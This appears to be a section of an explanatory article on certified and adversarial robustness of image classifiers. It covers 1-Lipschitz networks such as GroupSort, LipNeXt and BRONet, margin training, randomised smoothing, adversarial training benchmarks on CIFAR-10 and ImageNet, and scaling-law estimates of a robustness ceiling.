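Suppose a network should compute |x| from a single number x. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. For x = 2 the pair is about (1.41, −1.41). ReLU changes this to (1.41, 0), and a last layer with two weights of 1/√2 returns 1, which is half of |x|. If we sort the pair in descending order instead, both x = 2 and x = −2 give (1.41, −1.41), and a last layer with weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns 2, which is |x|. The ReLU version would have margins half as large, so we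 would certify only half the radius even though the decision boundary was in the same place.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) introduced an activation called GroupSort for this reason. GroupSort splits a layer's weighted sums into small groups and sorts each group. If a group contains 5 and 3 and a perturbation adds 0.1 to the 3, the output changes from (5, 3) to (5, 3.1), so the change keeps its size. Sorting is nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

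ReLU works better in a residual layer. A layer that computes x − 2 ReLU(x) returns −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant on any bounded region.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some units and leaves the rest unchanged. When it does this to half the units, the operation is equivalent to sorting in pairs, up to a rotation. When Hu and colleagues varied the share of units from half to all, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at their smallest radius stayed between 72.5% and 73.2%.

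These networks have many nonlinear layers, none of which can enlarge a change in its input, so stacking nonlinearities does not necessarily magnify a perturbation.

### Training for wide margins

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have margins close to zero, so training has to enlarge them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* does this by adding √2 c L to every score except that of the correct class, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and c is the radius we want to certify. If L is 1 and c is 0.5, training adds about 0.71 to each wrong class's score, so the correct class's score has to be more than 0.71 above the others to remain the highest.

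If c is too large, the best solution is a function that gives every image the same scores. Smaller values of c give something between this function and an ordinary classifier, so wider margins tend to lower accuracy. BRONet's training loss reduces this drop in accuracy by giving less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target.

The limit for the whole network doesn't have to be 1. *LiST* chooses a limit L and gives each of 18 layers a constant of L^(1/18), which is about 1.14 when L is 10.

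### How much can the best networks guarantee?

The table gives Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for three designs. All radii are in the l2 norm. The generated images are training images made by a diffusion model.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
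| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

An attacker limited to a radius of 36/255 could change 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by one step each. The usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table.

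On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy. A separate version, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 1 lets an attacker who spreads the change evenly alter each colour value by only about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

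The loss of clean accuracy is moderate on CIFAR-10 and severe on ImageNet. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The most accurate LipNeXt models score about 7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 34 points lower on ImageNet, where the version for a radius of 1 trails the best ordinary classifier by about 50 points.

Larger networks and more data have both helped. LipNeXt kept improving on ImageNet as it grew. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, further growth raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which is a form of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the gain in accuracy.

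The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. A common method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors of this general kind in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than that figure allows. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole procedure.

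Randomised smoothing provides a similar guarantee without changing the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. The average of the predictions over the noise changes slowly as the image changes, even if the network is very sensitive. However, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

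### Adversarial training without a proof

Adversarial training also limits how much a perturbation grows, as Bakiskan and colleagues measured, but it sets no limit that holds for every input.

Bunzel compared 98 CIFAR-10 models under an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The most robust, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Mądry and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 46% in 2017. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, Amini and colleagues reached 62.12%.

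Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet models still had an average clean accuracy of 77.9%, about 21 points higher than the best LipNeXt's.

The results under an l2 limit allow a fairer comparison with certified networks. Bunzel lists 20 CIFAR-10 models tested with AutoAttack at a limit of 0.5. Their average robust accuracy was 76.4%, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy was only 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. Part of this gap may come from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Another part probably comes from images that LipNeXt would classify correctly under any permitted attack but can't certify, because its actual slope near them is smaller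 than the proven bound.

### Adjusting the hidden layers

*MeanSparse* inserts an operator behind each activation function of an adversarially trained network to suppress variation around a feature's average value. Amini and colleagues found that this variation contributes little to accuracy on clean images, and that removing it strongly weakens adversarial perturbations. The operator raised the best earlier CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The extra 1.6 points are less certain than the earlier result, because AutoAttack is only a minimal test and this kind of operator could hide gradients that the attack needs.

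*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) strengthens some hidden activations and weakens others. Adding this method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised the paper's combined measure of accuracy under several attacks by 4.99 points on CIFAR-10, but modestly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

Other methods penalise the change in selected hidden layers during training. Penalising the absolute change in one layer may not make the network more robust, because training can satisfy the penalty by scaling that layer down and the next one up. Penalties on the relative change prevent this, as do limits on every layer.

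### What holds robust accuracy down?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether adversarial training simply needs more computation. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. For perfect images, they modelled the loss as

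loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, and E remains.

The fitted model helped in choosing a better balance between network size and data. The resulting network reached the 73.71% that *MeanSparse* later improved on, after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. According to the same model, robust accuracy levels off near 90% however large the network and dataset become. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. This estimate extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude for one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could change it a lot.

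Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for the cause of the predicted ceiling in the attacked images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 images that the best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming people classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. For 39% of those, most of the human viewers chose the same wrong class as the network.

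Papernot and McDaniel had expected that a good defence would force an attacker to change what a person sees. That seems to have happened for these 727 images, although three viewers from the research team are a small and not very independent panel. For each of the other 1,902 images, either at least one viewer confidently named the original class or two of the four viewers chose it. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.
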